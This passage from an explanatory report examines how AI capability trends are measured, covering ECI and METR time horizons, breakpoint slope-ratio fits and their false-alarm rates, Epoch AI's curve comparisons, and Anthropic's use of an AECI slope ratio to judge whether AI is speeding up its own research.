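| GPT-5.1 | 163.4 | 3.7 hours |

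With unrounded horizons, the two measures put 14 of the 15 model pairs in the same order. This is real agreement, although some horizons are almost tied and the METR intervals overlap widely. The sizes of the gaps match less well. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released on the same day, are 3.2 points apart on capability, but one horizon is twice the other. The capability values here come from developers' own reports, so this comparison doesn't bypass those reports entirely.

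A good fit is also weak evidence about models beyond the data. Donahue fitted six kinds of curve to 19 earlier models to predict Claude Mythos Preview's horizon before METR had measured it. All six had an R² above 0.90, but their predictions ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, and the curve with the highest R² gave the lowest prediction. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a horizon of about 124 hours for Claude Fable 5.2, which has an ECI of 174. That is far above the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable.

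The confirmation is also weaker because both measures rely heavily on well-specified problems, many of them in software, that a program can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems, so a developer that trains for them can raise both measures without improving a model as much at other work. Epoch AI found a possible sign of this in WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Unlike other measures, an index built from it showed no acceleration, perhaps because recent training hasn't focused on that set-up.

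Work inside companies may differ even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones. This is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to a model. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the internal tasks are messier than METR's.

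Pretraining loss has much less in common with the other measures, and its trend differs from theirs in 2026. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, so progress on benchmarks and progress on loss need not speed up together.

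Open-weight models allow a more direct check, because anyone can measure their loss on the same text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models with the same loss, ECI rises 52% as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web text and mixed data. If closed models behave the same way, a trend in loss would miss about half of the progress that benchmarks measure.

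## Can such trends show that progress is speeding up?

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss, joined at a breakpoint, the date when the slope changes. It estimated that the loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. Researchers use the same method on capability scales to check whether AI progress is accelerating. The method often finds a change in slope where there is none, and a real change can have several causes.

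### Two lines and a ratio

For capability *C* at time *t*, with a breakpoint at time *k*, the fit is:

*C* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *k*)

The last term is zero until the breakpoint, so the slope is *b* before it and *b* + *c* after it. The slope ratio, (*b* + *c*)/*b*, compares the two. A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled. The analyst can fix the breakpoint in advance, or try many dates and keep the one that fits best.

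Suppose a developer releases a record-setting model every six months.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since first release | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Capability | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 155 |

With the breakpoint at Model 4, the slope rises from 10 to 20 points per year, a ratio of 2. But the second slope depends entirely on Model 5. If Model 6 scores 165, the faster pace has continued. If it scores 160, the developer made one extra gain of 5 points and then went back to 10 points per year. The same fit then gives slopes of 10.5 and 15.3, a ratio of 1.45, even though the faster pace did not last. It would take several more models at 10 points per year to bring the ratio close to 1.

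Noise makes the two cases harder to tell apart. Even if Model 6 scores 165, a single straight line fitted to all six models is typically off by only about 2 points, roughly the standard error of a new frontier model's ECI.

### How often is the alarm false?

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. They generated model capabilities that suddenly started rising faster and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then calculated benchmark scores from both. They fitted their capability scale to the scores alone and used a computer to choose the breakpoint for the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

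When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Larger accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

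However, the method detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in synthetic data that had none. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on how often progress really speeds up. Suppose the pace doubles in one of every ten periods examined, and the method always detects it. With a false alarm rate of 38%, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones (0.38 × 90), so only 23% of the alarms would be real. Even with the lowest false alarm rate from the tests, 44% would be real. Requiring a higher ratio or waiting for more models would reduce the false alarms but also delay the true ones.

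### The bend of 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real scores, it put a breakpoint in April 2024 (the caption of their graph gives March). Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units per year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, or about 8 and 16 points per year on the ECI. They give the ratio as 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for an acceleration. Falling short of it means little, because a threshold of 1.9 would have been just as reasonable. They also note that the doubling time of METR's time horizons may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast.

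OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, could have caused the acceleration even though the breakpoint is several months earlier. The two fitted lines have to meet, so the fit can't represent a sudden jump and places the breakpoint earlier instead. Suppose capability jumped by 3 points in September and its growth rate rose from 8 to 16 points per year. The old and new lines would then cross 3 / (16 − 8) ≈ 0.4 years before the jump, in late April.

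To test the frontier trend as a forecast, Ho and colleagues also extended it for a year from the start of September 2024, which they deliberately chose as a bad time to forecast from. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader study that compares how well eight kinds of curve predict later results. It covers four measures:

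- the ECI, which Epoch AI extended back to March 2022 with an earlier estimate for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from answers to individual questions in MATH, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the MathArena collection
- an index built from WeirdML V2, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks

These are the curves, with *y* for the measure and *t* for time:

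| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest, which need not meet |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint if the better fit justifies the extra complexity |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 |
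| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *t*₀ |

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. The first used only models that set a record at release, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best value available on each day. The fourth did the same but drew straight lines between records, so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

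A curve with more parameters usually fits known data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, which for the ECI meant models up to June 2024, and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next result and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window validation. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months.

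In the invented series, for example, a straight line through Models 1 to 5 predicts 159 for Model 6, while the two-piece fit predicts 165. If Model 6 scores 160, the straight line's prediction is closer, even though the two-piece fit matched the first five models perfectly.

Epoch AI left out single models or blocks of days in turn to see how much the ranking depended on a few results. It counted a curve among the best if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

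Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onward, however the data were prepared out of the four ways tested. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best. This split implies a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, then progress about two to three times as fast as among non-reasoning models. But other accelerating curves predicted some of the measures about as well, so the study can't determine the exact growth rate. This matters for forecasts because a pair of straight lines and a hyperbola can look alike over two years and then diverge widely.

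On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best, but Epoch AI cautions that the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to detect. The unusual test conditions described earlier are another reason for caution.

Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks a computer can't easily check, since the three measures that show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics. These measures are not three independent confirmations, because FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME also count towards the ECI. Epoch AI also chose where to split the data after it knew that reasoning models had succeeded, which gave the reasoning split an advantage that the validation could not remove.

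### A slope ratio in a safety assessment

Anthropic uses a slope ratio to help assess whether a new model is dangerous. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, a model can cross a risk threshold by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The concern is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. To monitor the pace of progress, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

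The AECI covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with the public ECI. An outsider can apply the method to public scores but can't reproduce Anthropic's figures. Mythos Preview's score is particularly uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

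Anthropic based the trend on each model's best setting and included only models that advanced its own frontier. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points per year, and with it at Claude Opus 4.6, from 15.7 to 67.4.

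The second ratio is so high because the later line depends on a single gain over two months, just as the ratio in the invented series depended on Model 5. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the later slope would have been about half as steep. The lower ratio is therefore more trustworthy, though it also relies heavily on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic found that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. To get error bars, it refitted the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars are probably too narrow, because any two samples share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives a spread only half the ordinary standard error. Even so, Anthropic describes the error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large.

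Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, which refits the scale at each past release date using only the data available then. This can show whether every new model looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It is the right check for a method with so many false alarms, but the card gives no figures from it. Anthropic's greatest concern was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered Mythos Preview's score.

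### Why Anthropic ruled out an AI-caused doubling

Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upward, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling of the pace.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is that human researchers made the advances behind the gains. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the models available at the time had not given them significant help. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but everyone else has to trust the company.

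Another reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview can only reflect help from earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor. This argument is sound, and anyone can check it, but it also means that the measure can't be used as a warning about a new model until that model has helped build another one.

The argument about productivity can be only partly checked. In a staff survey, respondents estimated on average that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic says that progress also requires computing power to test ideas, so it estimates that the overall pace less than doubled. It estimates that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that productivity uplift, or about 40-fold.

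Suppose that the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some power *e*. If a 40-fold uplift doubles the pace, then

*e* = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3. But if *e* were 0.4, the same uplift would give a factor of 1.7, and a 5.7-fold uplift would be enough for a doubling. The card doesn't give Anthropic's value for this exponent, so outsiders can't tell how close the company was to its threshold.

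Finally, employees claimed in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Outsiders can't check these cases either. Anthropic admits that following up only positive claims introduces some selection bias, because it would miss contributions that nobody had noticed.

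### Did the bend last?

Later system cards from 2026 show what happened next.

| Card | Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | not given | 11 |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 46 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio, and the ratio didn't change. Both Opus models were on the old trend line.

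Mythos 5 was the first real test of whether AI help had started a feedback loop, because it advanced the frontier. Anthropic argued that such a loop should put each new model further above the old trend line than the last. Mythos 5 was about as far above it as Mythos Preview. According to the June card, it scored 2.4 points more than the best version of Mythos Preview, roughly two months later. That is about 14 points per year, close to the old slope. At twice the old pace, the gain would have been about 5 points.

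METR also tested Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but METR found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. This support is only partly independent because METR also relied on some information from Anthropic.

In July, Opus 5 nominally had the highest AECI so far, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope ratio too. Its lead over Mythos 5 was far too small to be statistically meaningful, so including it would probably have changed little. It was also the first Opus model above the old trend line. Anthropic said the picture was "not conclusive" and didn't interpret this as another change of slope.

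By September, Anthropic had a firmer view. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that Mythos Preview was probably a one-time jump that raised the whole trend line without permanently speeding up later progress. This corresponds to the case in the invented series where Model 6 scores 160. The September fit also lowered Mythos 5 to 159.5 and Opus 5 to 160.7, so subtracting one row of the table from another would be misleading. Within that fit, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points above Mythos 5, a rate of somewhat more than 10 points per year.

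Two gains close to the old pace are reasonable evidence that the April bend in the trend did not last, but the intervals are too wide to exclude a smaller acceleration. The same question applies to Claude Fable 5.2, whose public ECI of 174 in November was about five months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line. Answering it will also require results from later models.

### Does capability have a natural unit?

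The choice of anchors doesn't affect the slope ratio, but other transformations of the scale do, even if they keep the models in the same order. This table shows one invented series in four units. The ratio is the average yearly gain after year 2 divided by the average yearly gain before it.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original capability points | 130 | 140 | 150 | 170 | 190 | 2 |
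| Same, with every gap above 150 halved | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 1 |
| Score on a test with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 1.3 |
| Task length in minutes, if it doubles every 5 points | 1 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 272 |

Whether progress in this series doubled, stayed constant or exploded depends on the unit. The problem affects real measures too. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 293 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6's 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it was only 1.3 doublings.

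Lewis argues that AI capability has no natural unit that would settle whether progress is speeding up. Without the ECI's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, the scores could only rank the models.

One reply is that only a strange choice of unit would remove the 2024 bend, since it would have to shrink the scale by about half, starting at exactly the level the frontier reached that spring. Lewis agrees that the choice of curve mostly affects small gaps and doesn't change the overall pattern. Another reply is that METR's time horizons show a similar bend, even though they measure difficulty in human time.

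Lewis's answer to the second reply is more troubling, because it suggests that both measures may have started rising faster only because their tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Suppose models have always gained 10 points per year in general knowledge and 20 in reasoning. An index that gives reasoning a weight of 20% rises by 12 points per year. If new tests raise that weight to 80%, the index rises by 18 points per year, and the slope ratio is 1.5 even though improvement did not speed up in either area.

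The benchmarks did change in other ways. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. METR's tasks also come from different collections, including one of very short software tasks, and METR's trend steepens at about the point where models have mastered those short tasks. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply because every step has to go right. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its score rises by 5 points on one-step tasks but by 25 points, from 35% to 60%, on ten-step tasks.

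WeirdML V2 offers a partial test, because it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope. If the bend came from changing benchmarks, WeirdML shouldn't show one, and it doesn't. But Epoch AI suggests this might also be because developers hadn't trained for that set-up or because the series is too short. Lewis describes the case that the bend is an artefact as far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may look steeper because most of the tested models have abilities close to the benchmarks' difficulty.

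Comparing several model families can help separate the explanations. If the scale is stretched above a certain level, each family's line should bend when that family reaches the level. If the real pace changed everywhere, all the lines should bend on the same date. The comparison works best when the families reach the same level at very different times. Open-weight models were only about three months behind in 2023–2025, so the two explanations predict dates for the bend in their line that are only about three months apart. That is too close to distinguish when the date of the bend is itself uncertain.

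The AECI allows a better test of whether a stretched scale could explain the jump of April 2026. If the scale were stretched everywhere above about 156, Mythos Preview would be above the old trend line and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would be on it, as Anthropic found. But later gains would also look larger, and Mythos 5 and 5.1 improved at about the old pace. A permanent stretch is therefore unlikely, unless real progress slowed at the same time. The scale could still exaggerate the one gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, where Anthropic had few benchmarks.

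### A faster trend and its cause

Even if the bend is real, scores can't show what caused it. Larger models, more computing power, more staff and better training methods can all speed up progress without any help from AI. Within a few months in 2024, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to reason in writing and use more computation for each answer. Epoch AI's "reasoning split" combines these changes, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

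Anthropic accounts for this in only one direction. It treats an acceleration as a reason to investigate further, and the lack of one as fairly good evidence that AI isn't speeding up progress. That second inference holds only if everything else that drives progress continues as before. In September, Anthropic wrote that its staff's use of recent models had been a key factor in keeping up the current pace. If human research alone would have slowed from 14 points per year to 9, and AI help added 5, the trend would still be a straight line rising 14 points per year.

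To measure AI's contribution, a company therefore needs evidence from inside its research, such as who produced an advance and how long the work would have taken without the model. Anthropic collects such measures, but it removed many of them from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. It says the measures do not show a sustained doubling caused by AI, but would be slow to reveal a very recent one. Anthropic was less confident in its low assessment of this risk in the August report than in earlier reports, partly because it was seeing "early signs of potential acceleration".
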